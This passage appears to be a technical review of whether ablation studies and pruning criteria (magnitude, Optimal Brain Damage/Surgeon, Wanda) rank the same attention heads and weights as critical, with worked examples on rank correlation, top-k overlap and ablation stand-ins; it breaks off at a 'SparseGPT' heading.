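# Whether Ablation and Pruning Criteria Identify the Same Critical Components in Neural Networks

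## What does it mean to call a component critical, and how is agreement between two rankings measured?

A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the output fits the training data. Trained networks usually contain more parts than they need, and researchers have two ways of scoring a network's parts. In ablation, they disable one part, typically by replacing its output with zero or an average, and measure how much worse the network performs. In pruning, they score every part by a rule called a pruning criterion, then permanently delete the lowest-scoring parts to make the network smaller.

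Researchers use ablation mainly to explain networks, and engineers use pruning mainly to run them with fewer computing resources. Both methods rank a network's components, and one might expect the rankings to be similar. If they are, an interpretability researcher could use a pruning score that is quick to compute to decide which components to study, and an engineer could use an ablation study to decide which to delete.

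A component is any part of a network that a researcher can remove and score. It is critical if removing it does a lot of damage, and redundant if removing it does little, given what else remains in the model. Most of the difficulty in telling the two apart comes from this dependence on the rest of the model.

### Heads, weights and masks

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and converts the result into a prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward network. Each block adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream,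 and all the layers pass information to one another through it.

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much attention each position pays to each of the others. The value matrix extracts a vector from every position, the head averages these vectors, weighted by attention, and the output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the products.

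Because the heads add up, removal is easy to write down. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attach a mask variable ξₕ to every head h, so that an attention block with n heads computes

ξ₁ · Att₁(x) + ξ₂ · Att₂(x) + … + ξₙ · Attₙ(x)

where Attₕ(x) is the output of head h on input x. With every mask at 1, this is the original model. Moving ξₕ from 1 to 0 deletes one term of the sum and touches no other term in that block, although every later layer now receives a different input.

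Masking also works for single weights, with one mask entry per weight, but it requires far more entries. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that appears throughout this literature, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), each with nearly 200,000 weights.

### One component or a whole set

The ablation score of a head is the model's loss with that head's mask at 0 and all other masks at 1, minus the loss of the intact model. (The loss is the error measure that training minimises.) Scoring all 144 of BERT's heads takes 145 evaluations, including one for the intact model. Michel and colleagues call a head with a score close to zero "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification is appropriate because the score is measured with the other 143 heads still in place.

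Pruning poses a different problem, which is to find the set of, say, 50 heads whose removal harms the network least. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) states this as a search over subsets. An exact solution requires a number of evaluations that doubles with every added component. The search is infeasible for the 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16, the image classifier pruned in the paper, and even BERT's 144 heads allow about 2 × 10⁴³ different masks. Practical pruning methods therefore score each component separately, rank the components by score, and remove as many as required from the bottom of the ranking.

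That shortcut is often unsafe, because it requires the joint effect of removing a set to be close to the sum of the separate effects, or at least to preserve their order. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. Adding up the scores would suggest that nearly all of these heads could be removed together. But when they removed heads cumulatively from the entire model, in order of a gradient-based score, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance fell sharply.

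Ranking components by ablating them one at a time can work well enough when few are removed. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) pruned only the 16-filter first layer of a network small enough for exhaustive search. They tried every combination of filters (12,870 when removing half) and compared the best with the result of a greedy procedure, which repeatedly ablates each remaining filter and deletes the one whose removal does the least harm. When few filters were removed, the exhaustive search was not significantly better. However, the greedy procedure has an advantage over a single ablation ranking because it measures the remaining filters again after each deletion.

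Some researchers score components in a way that falls between ablating one component and searching over sets of them. For example, *See What I See, Know What I Think*, a 2026 paper on communication between language-model agents, used 200 random masks over 1,152 heads, each disabling about 5% of them, and ran the full system on 100 examples per mask. It then fitted a regression that assigns every head a share of the lost accuracy. A head's score reflects its effect in models that already lack about 57 other heads, so a study can report "ablation-based importance" without removing any single head from an otherwise intact model. The paper treats the additive formula as a ranking heuristic and does not assume that heads act independently.

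### Skeletonization, the common ancestor

Ablation scores and pruning criteria began as one idea. In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed to trim networks by assessing the relevance of each unit, and they wanted the same measure to serve two ends: understanding a network's behaviour and improving its performance. Their definition of relevance is an ablation score:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

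where E is the error on the training set. The trouble was cost. Every unit needs its own pass through the whole training set, so the work grows with the number of units times the number of training examples.

Their remedy was to multiply each unit's output by a coefficient αᵢ, like the mask above. Relevance is then the error at αᵢ = 0 minus the error at αᵢ = 1. Since αᵢ can also take values between 0 and 1, backpropagation can compute the slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 for all units at once. If the error changed linearly between αᵢ = 1 and αᵢ = 0, the negative of this slope would equal the relevance, so Mozer and Smolensky used −∂E/∂αᵢ as their estimate. Taylor scores, a large family of modern pruning criteria, descend from this step. Their main weakness also comes from it, because the error need not change linearly.

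One of their toy problems compares three rankings. A network receives four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct answer are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. Input A alone is enough to solve the problem, but the trained weights fall off gradually, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, much as the correlations do. Relevance measured by ablation is 5.36 for A and negligible for the others. The derivative estimate of relevance is 0.46 for A and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. Ablation and its estimate agree that only A is critical, while the weight sizes suggest that B and C matter too.

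However, the two measures seem to agree less when we compare their full rankings. The derivative ranks B last of the four inputs, while the connection strengths rank it second. The order among inputs that hardly matter is close to arbitrary, but a statistic that counts every position in a ranking also counts differences in that order.

### Whether the rest of the model may adapt

Mozer and Smolensky measured relevance in a fixed network, deleted the least relevant unit, and retrained before measuring again. Later work often kept only one half of that loop. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a head's importance when all other heads stay fixed from its importance when they can adjust to its absence.

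Wen and colleagues raise the distinction to explain an apparent contradiction between two 2019 studies. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled single heads and found that the most important head in a layer tended not to have an interpretable attention pattern. Voita and colleagues fine-tuned a model under a penalty on the number of active heads, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions, such as tracking position or syntax. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the findings differ because the two studies measured different kinds of importance. They did not test this, but it is plausible. Training never requires a model to cope with the sudden loss of one head, so the damage in a fixed model may partly occur because the model has not adapted to the loss. Fine-tuning lets the rest of the model adapt, but after enough of it, the head in a given position may no longer do what it did before,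 and its survival is then little evidence about the original model.

A network's loss immediately after pruning can be a poor guide to its accuracy after retraining. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, pruned networks in many random ways, recorded the loss immediately after each cut, then retrained the networks and tested them again. They compared the rankings before and after retraining using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In a very small digit classifier with a fifth of one layer removed, lower loss after pruning went with higher accuracy after retraining, with an absolute tau between 0.60 and 0.76. On three standard image classifiers, the absolute tau was only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19.

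Feng and colleagues also pruned attention heads in a vision transformer. In 26 of the 45 pairs formed from ten pruned models, the model with the lower loss right after pruning was less accurate after retraining. Ten models are too few to distinguish this result from chance. The convolutional results are much stronger, and they mean that an ablation score can be accurate about the fixed model but nearly useless for choosing what to delete before retraining. Feng and colleagues add that the loss after pruning remains a good guide when no retraining follows, as with SparseGPT, which prunes large language models in one pass.

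### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Ablation scores and pruning scores come in different units, so researchers usually compare the orders they produce. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For N components, take the difference d between each component's two ranks and compute

1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (N · (N² − 1))

The result is −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, 0 when the two are unrelated, and 1 when they are identical. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues used this measure to test pruning criteria against one-at-a-time ablation, which they called the "oracle". They confirmed that a random ranking scored 0.0.

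Top-k overlap measures something narrower. One takes the k highest components from each ranking and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either set (the Jaccard overlap). Suppose that ten heads, A to J, receive these ranks:

| Head | Rank by ablation | Rank by pruning criterion | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E to J | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0 each |

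The squared differences sum to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90, which most readers would call strong agreement. The two most important heads are A and B by ablation but C and D by the pruning criterion, so the overlap at k = 2 is zero. At k = 3, the sets share A and C out of four distinct heads, an overlap of 0.5. At k = 4, the sets are identical.

An engineer who wants to delete six heads or fewer will delete the same ones with either ranking, but a researcher who has time to study only two heads will study different ones depending on the ranking. If the same shuffle had occurred among the last four heads instead, the correlation would still be 0.90, but the rankings would agree on which heads are most critical and disagree on which two to delete first. In a larger model, the correlation can be even higher when the top heads differ completely. If two rankings of BERT's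 144 heads are identical except that the top 14 are exchanged as a block with the next 14, the correlation is 0.99 and the top-14 overlap is zero.

Overlap also needs a baseline, because random sets share members too. If someone draws two sets of k components at random from N, each member of one set has a chance of k/N of belonging to the other. On average they share k²/N components, and together they cover 2k − k²/N. Dividing the one by the other gives a chance overlap of approximately

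k / (2N − k)

The formula slightly underestimates chance overlap for small sets. For two heads out of ten, it gives 0.11, while the exact average is 0.14. For the top 14 of 144 heads, chance is about 0.05, so an overlap of 0.4 would be far above chance. For the top half of any large list, chance is one third. If two criteria each keep 90% of a model's weights, the kept sets will overlap by about 0.82 even if both criteria are random, while the deleted sets will overlap by about 0.05. The same experiment can therefore appear to show strong agreement or almost none, depending on which set is reported.

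### How much agreement the data allow

Most scores are estimates from a limited sample, the calibration set, and a second sample gives somewhat different scores and rankings. This puts a noise ceiling on every comparison, because we should not expect two scores to agree with each other better than each agrees with itself when recomputed on fresh data.

Psychological test theory gives a more precise limit. If the errors in two scores are independent, the highest expected correlation between them is the square root of the product of their self-correlations. For example, a precise score with a self-correlation of 0.9 and a noisy one with 0.4 should correlate at no more than about 0.6, even if both measure exactly the same property. More data raises this limit. Making the calibration set four times as large should raise a self-correlation of 0.5 to about 0.8. Two scores from the same calibration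 set don't fully meet the independence condition because they share some of that sample's random variation, so they may agree better than they would on separate samples.

Few studies measure how well ablation scores from different data agree with each other, which puts a ceiling on how well another criterion can be expected to match them. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues ablated the components of an image classifier on training data and again on test data, and found a correlation of 95.67% between the two sets of scores. In the same paper, their derivative-based criteria reached a rank correlation above 93% with ablation on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the ceiling is similar for those networks, the remaining disagreement between the criteria and ablation is mostly noise.

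Attention heads appear to be a harder case. Michel and colleagues repeated their head ablations on text from a different domain and found a correlation above 0.5 with the original effects. The correlation fell short of 1 partly because the domain changed, so the true ceiling is higher. But when only eight of 96 heads have a statistically detectable effect, the order of the other 88 is largely sampling noise. Two scores could agree completely about the eight and still have only a modest rank correlation over all 96.

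### Comparing the damage

A third test is to prune the model by each ranking separately and compare the resulting losses. If the losses match at every level of sparsity (the fraction of components removed), the rankings agree functionally, even if the components removed are different.

Michel and colleagues ran such a test, removing heads in steps of 10%, least important first, once in the order of a gradient-based score and once in the order of the single-head ablation results. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) includes a similar comparison of orders based on accuracy loss, a Taylor score and an attribution score, and the attribution order performed about as well as the Taylor order. In the experiments for *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the researchers instead disabled heads from the top of each ranking downwards, so a good ranking causes damage early, and plotted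 the results alongside those for five random orderings. All such curves must meet once no heads are left, so the rankings can be distinguished only before that point.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) compares the top six heads in a text classifier under a combined score and under each of its two ingredients. For heads that support positive classifications, removing the six chosen by the combined score lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 0.014, compared with 0.009 and 0.007 for the ingredients. For heads that support negative classifications, one of the ingredients found the most damaging six, with a loss of 0.015 compared with 0.009 for each of the other two scores. Differences this small mean little without knowing the loss from removing six random heads, so random orderings are worth including.

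Two rankings can also agree functionally while disagreeing completely about components. Mozer and Smolensky gave an example in 1989. Their network had to sort trains into eastbound and westbound from seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. In all 100 runs, skeletonization cut the seven inputs down to one of these pairs. Random deletion would succeed 9.5% of the time, since two of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient. Two runs that ended with different pairs would sort the trains equally well, but their top-2 overlap would be zero.

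## How does ablation score a component, and which choices change the result?

To score an attention head by ablation, a researcher runs the intact model on a calibration set and records the loss. They then rerun the model on the same text, replacing the head's output with a stand-in value at every token position and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. The head's score is the increase in loss. They repeat this for each head, one at a time.

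Researchers usually replace an attention head's output just before the head's output matrix, while it is still a short vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in many interpretability studies, this vector has 64 entries and the residual stream has 768. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, intervene at this point so that the replacement can only affect the residual stream in directions the head can write to.

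*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, notes that researchers often don't state three of the choices ablation requires: the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution (the sample of inputs that supplies the replacement).

### What stands in for the missing head

**Zero ablation** replaces the head's output with zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream, just as if it had been deleted. But if a head adds much the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector even though it carries no information about the text. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, would make zero a natural sign of absence. However, Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a network to spread its work over more components, so it would change the importance researchers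 want to measure.

**Mean ablation** replaces the head's output with its average over a reference sample. This keeps whatever the head does on every input and removes whatever varies. The average may be a value the head never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. Averages can also leak information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position. Only the longest prompt in a dataset reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions.

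**Resample ablation** replaces the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. The replacement is a value that the head really produces, but it carries information about that other input.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a stand-in can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and is always certain of its answer. If the component's information disappears, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. The resulting loss of log 2, or about 0.69, measures the contribution of that information. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite, which overstates that contribution.

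Li and Janson's own method, **optimal ablation**, replaces the output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The score can never be higher than a zero, mean or resample score. Zero and the mean are both constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. A resampled value is drawn independently of the current input, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. Since the optimal constant also contains no information about the input, they attribute the entire difference between the scores to spoofing.

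### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one saved from a contrasting input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the second prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, the swap changes only what the component contributes to telling the landmarks apart.

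The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for putting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and "denoising" for the reverse. If a later component needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one has no effect. Zero, mean and resample ablation all disturb a clean run, as noising does, so they can miss both members of a redundant pair.

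Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. This is good advice for an interpretability researcher with a precise question, but it suits an engineer less well, because patching only measures the effect of differences between two prompts. A component that is equally necessary for both prompts gets a patching score near zero, even though deleting it could ruin the model's answers to both.

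*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this point for a simplified model, in which the components' contributions add up to a single decision score. Let αᵢ be component i's level on the current input, δᵢ the difference between its levels on the two inputs, and βᵢ its weight in the decision. Patching the component changes the score by βᵢδᵢ, and ablating it changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ. Suppose two components each have a weight of 1. The first has a level of 5 on the current input and 5.1 on the other, so patching changes the score by 0.1 and ablation changes it by −5. The second has levels of 0.1 and 5.1, so patching changes the score by 5 and ablation changes it by −0.1. The two methods rank the components in opposite orders by size of effect, even though both measurements are exact.

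### How much of a score is lost information

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Each prompt mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They scored each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks by the divergence between the predictions of the ablated and intact models. They also included counterfactual ablation, a form of patching in which the second prompt is the same except for the names.

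| Stand-in | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this score (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the zero-ablation score and 67% of the mean-ablation score came from feeding the model misleading values, and the rest from lost information. This split is approximate. Sometimes no constant is neutral, and the optimal score then still includes some spoofing. Li and Janson also concede that a fitted constant might activate mechanisms that the model did not use for the task before, which would make a component look less important than it is. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, but indirect object identification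 is fairly simple.

The rank correlations matter more for comparisons with pruning. The zero and counterfactual ablation rankings of the same components, in the same model and on the same task, correlated at only 0.59. A pruning criterion that reproduced one ranking perfectly would seem to agree only moderately with ablation if a researcher tested it against the other. Optimal ablation came closest to the counterfactual ranking, but this doesn't show that either ranking is correct. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its prompts differ in only a few tokens, which limits spoofing.

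Zero ablation is the closer match to ordinary pruning, because both replace the head's output with zero. The pruned model suffers the resulting damage whether it comes from deletion or spoofing. Li and Janson mention that some pruning methods instead replace the removed block with a trained constant, and for these the optimal ablation score is the closer match.

### Whether different stand-ins find different components

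Researchers often use ablation to search for a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out a particular task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that different stand-ins can produce different circuits from the same model and task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required a larger circuit than mean ablation to perform well. Its explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers, so the search has to keep the irrelevant component.

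The stand-in also affects how good a known circuit looks. Li and Janson took two circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, one for identifying indirect objects and one for comparing years, and searched automatically for better ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses 29% and 42% lower than those of the hand-made circuits. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-made ones had losses 70% to 85% lower, which makes the hand-made circuits look further from the best possible.

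However, a larger and more recent comparison found that the choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks from five language models with two to four billion parameters. They measured the drop in accuracy for 180 combinations of model, task and circuit under both methods, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons.

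These findings are compatible because Li and Subramani chose their circuits beforehand with gradient-based scores and used the same circuits for both kinds of ablation. Their result means that zero and mean ablation give largely similar estimates of the damage from removing a given set of components, often dozens of them. It does not show whether the two methods would rank single heads in the same order, which is where Li and Janson found the larger differences.

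Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation of why the stand-in matters. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. For a neuron with activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they define the dose of a stand-in v as

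λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal that separates the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which removes the signal for "true" and also inserts a signal for "false" stronger than the false statement's own. If the activations for another pair are 5 and 4, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −9. A dataset mean of 2 would be neutral for the first pair but give a dose of −5 for the second. An average ablation score therefore combines interventions whose strengths vary widely with the data. The experiments cover only one task and mostly single neurons, and they mainly study how other components compensate for an ablation. But the arithmetic holds for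 any component whose output is a single number.

### What later heads may change

A head can change both the information that later heads copy and the positions they attend to. Ordinary ablation, also called full ablation, allows both effects to occur.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an alternative called pattern-preserving ablation. The researcher runs the intact model once and saves every attention pattern. In a second run, they set one head's output to zero and force all heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads then attend to the same tokens as in the first run, and only the content they copy can change. If a head's sole function is to help a later head attend to the right token, full ablation should give it a high score and pattern-preserving ablation a score near zero.

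Full ablation matches pruning more closely because the other heads' attention patterns can change after a head is deleted. Not all published head scores use full ablation. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, removed heads one at a time from small language models and kept the original attention of all the others. They scored each head by how well the model's word probabilities predicted human reading times after the removal, rather than by loss. A head that ranks highly on this measure may not be one the model needs to predict text.

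### Effects that cancel

An ablation score is normally an average over many inputs, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If removing head A raises the loss by 0.5 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its average score is zero, the same as that of a head that does nothing. If removing head B raises the loss by 0.1 on every input, B scores 0.1 and ranks above A. Averaging the absolute changes instead reverses the order, because A then scores 0.5 and B still scores 0.1.

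The right order depends on the purpose. Deleting A leaves the average loss unchanged, so an engineer who cares only about that average can remove it safely, at least on inputs like those in the calibration set. But A still matters to a researcher who wants to know which heads affect the model's behaviour. Removing some heads improved Michel and colleagues' translation model, so heads with negative effects are common enough for this difference to matter.

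One remedy is to compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's predictions instead of the correct answers. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so effects on different inputs can't cancel. But according to Heimersheim and Nanda, KL divergence also registers changes that a researcher may not care about. For instance, a head that shifts probability between two equally good synonyms would get a positive score. Taking absolute values has a similar problem, because random fluctuations no longer average out and even a useless head may seem to have some effect.

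Using a different metric can also change the order of components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit (the model's raw score for that token) may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely it was before. Accuracy does not change until the top answer does, so it can miss a head that makes a small contribution. The choice of tokens to score can matter as well.

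### The cost of measuring every component

Evaluating BERT once for each of its 144 heads is feasible, but the compute required grows quickly in larger models. The largest model in Li and Subramani's study has 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, so patching each of them on 1,000 examples would take almost 1.2 million forward passes for a single task. Their models also have between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons each, and patching those one by one on the same number of examples would take hundreds of millions of passes. Optimal ablation takes even more compute because it has to fit a constant for every component.

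Gradients avoid the repetition. Li and Subramani describe an approximation called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching component c as

(a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

where a_c(x) and a_c(x′) are the component's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and L is the metric. One forward pass on each input supplies the activations, and a single backward pass supplies the gradients for all components at once. The cost per example is therefore about the same for ten components as for 300,000.

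Like Mozer and Smolensky's derivative, the estimate relies on the change being roughly linear. It fails badly when the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation, because the score is then small however much the component matters. Li and Subramani used two refinements, one that averages the gradient at five points between the clean and corrupted inputs and one that modifies the rules of the backward pass. Both are meant to approximate patching results, but their scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits they selected overlapped by 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components.

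Some of this disagreement may come from the direction of the swap. The second method corresponds to denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, and denoising can give different results from noising even when both are exact. The low correlation shows that two gradient-based substitutes for the same kind of experiment can rank a model's components quite differently, but it doesn't show how far either method is from the patching results it approximates.

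## How do pruning criteria score heads and weights?

A pruning criterion estimates the damage from removing a component without rerunning the model for each one. The estimate comes from the weights, the activations in a forward pass, or the gradients in a backward pass. Every criterion ignores something to save computation, and its ranking is most likely to differ from an ablation ranking when the ignored part matters.

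### Magnitude

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It scores a weight w by |w|. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) uses w², which ranks the weights in the same order. Computing either score requires only the weights, not data.

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size alone, ignoring both the loss and the inputs. A weight contributes to a layer's output by multiplying an input, so its size is a fair guide to its contribution only if the inputs have similar magnitudes, as *Wanda++* (2025) notes. In large language models they often don't. In models above about six billion parameters, a few input features are roughly 100 times larger than the rest, and removing them badly damages predictions. When Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned OPT-175B, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and failed completely beyond 30%. Their method,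 *SparseGPT*, reached 60% with a minor loss of accuracy.

### Second derivatives of the loss

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error that results from deleting it. This is an ablation score for a single weight. They considered it far too laborious to measure directly, so they predicted it with a Taylor series. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the error changes by

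δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the gradient, the hᵢⱼ are second derivatives, and the third sum covers all pairs of different weights. The second derivatives together form the Hessian matrix H. In a fully trained network the gradient is zero, so the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the third sum, which contains the interactions between weights, and the higher-order terms. Deleting weight k changes it by −uₖ, which leaves

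sₖ = ½ hₖₖuₖ²

By this score, a large weight can be safe to delete if the error is nearly flat in its direction. Computing all the hₖₖ takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

Without the interaction terms, the predicted effect of deleting a set of parameters is the sum of their saliencies. Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The prediction was good for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual error rose above the predicted error, partly because the neglected interactions became more important.

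Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian and let the other weights change to compensate for the deletion. They called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. It minimises ½ δwᵀHδw, the predicted rise in error, under the condition that weight q becomes zero, so δw_q = −w_q. The derivation takes three steps:

1. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the condition, the minimum satisfies Hδw + μe_q = 0, where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. Therefore δw = −μH⁻¹e_q.
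2. Entry q of δw must equal −w_q, which gives μ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq.
3. Substituting δw into ½ δwᵀHδw gives the score L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, and Optimal Brain Surgeon gives the same score as Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise its score is never higher, because the best adjustment of the other weights is at least as good as no adjustment. Optimal Brain Damage estimates the damage with the rest of the network fixed, as in ablation, while Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the damage that remains after the other weights are adjusted. A weight may therefore score high on the first and low on the second if other weights can compensate for its removal.

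Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem. The other two failed even after retraining. When they trained the network from other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes chose the correct weight to delete, but Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

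The full Hessian is too large for modern models. It had about 6.5 million entries for Le Cun and colleagues' small network and would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion weights. Many pruning methods for large language models are therefore designed to preserve the output of one layer at a time instead of the model's loss.

### Wanda

A linear layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight from input j to output i as

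Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the calibration set. They call the method Wanda. It needs the weights and the activations from a single forward pass, but no gradients.

If Wᵢⱼ is deleted and nothing else changes, output i changes by −Wᵢⱼxⱼ on each token. Summed over tokens, the squared changes equal Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖², the square of Wanda's score. Wanda therefore ranks single weights exactly as zero ablation would if the damage were measured at the layer's output. *Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025) also shows that Wanda makes the optimal choice when only one weight is removed and the others stay fixed. But the score ignores everything after the layer, so a change in an output that later layers barely use counts as much as an equal change in one that determines the prediction.

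In the following example, a layer has two inputs with norms 1 and 8 and the weight matrix

| | Input 1 (norm 1) | Input 2 (norm 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 10 | −2 |

Multiplying each weight's size by the norm of its input gives the Wanda scores:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Output 2 | 10 | 16 |

Suppose we delete one weight for each output. Magnitude pruning removes 1 and −2, the two weights on the second input. Wanda removes 4 and 10, the two weights on the first input, so the two methods delete entirely different weights. The squared error in the layer's output is 8² + 16² = 320 with magnitude pruning and 4² + 10² = 116 with Wanda.

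Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output. If we instead removed the two weights with the lowest Wanda scores in the whole matrix, we would delete 4 and 1. With uncorrelated inputs the error would be only 80, but the first output would always be zero. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights separately for each output consistently worked better for language models, even with magnitude scores, but not for image classifiers. Pruning that gives the smallest layer error is therefore not always best for the model. Because Wanda compares weights within each output, ranking all the weights in a matrix by Wanda score does not give the ranking it uses to prune.

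The scores depend on the calibration text and on earlier deletions. Wanda prunes the layers in order and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it, whereas one-at-a-time ablation leaves the earlier layers intact. In *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) pruned half the weights of BLOOM, a multilingual model with seven billion parameters. Pruning worsened its predictions less, even in English, when the calibration text contained 20 languages in proportion to the training data than when it was all English.

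### SparseGPT

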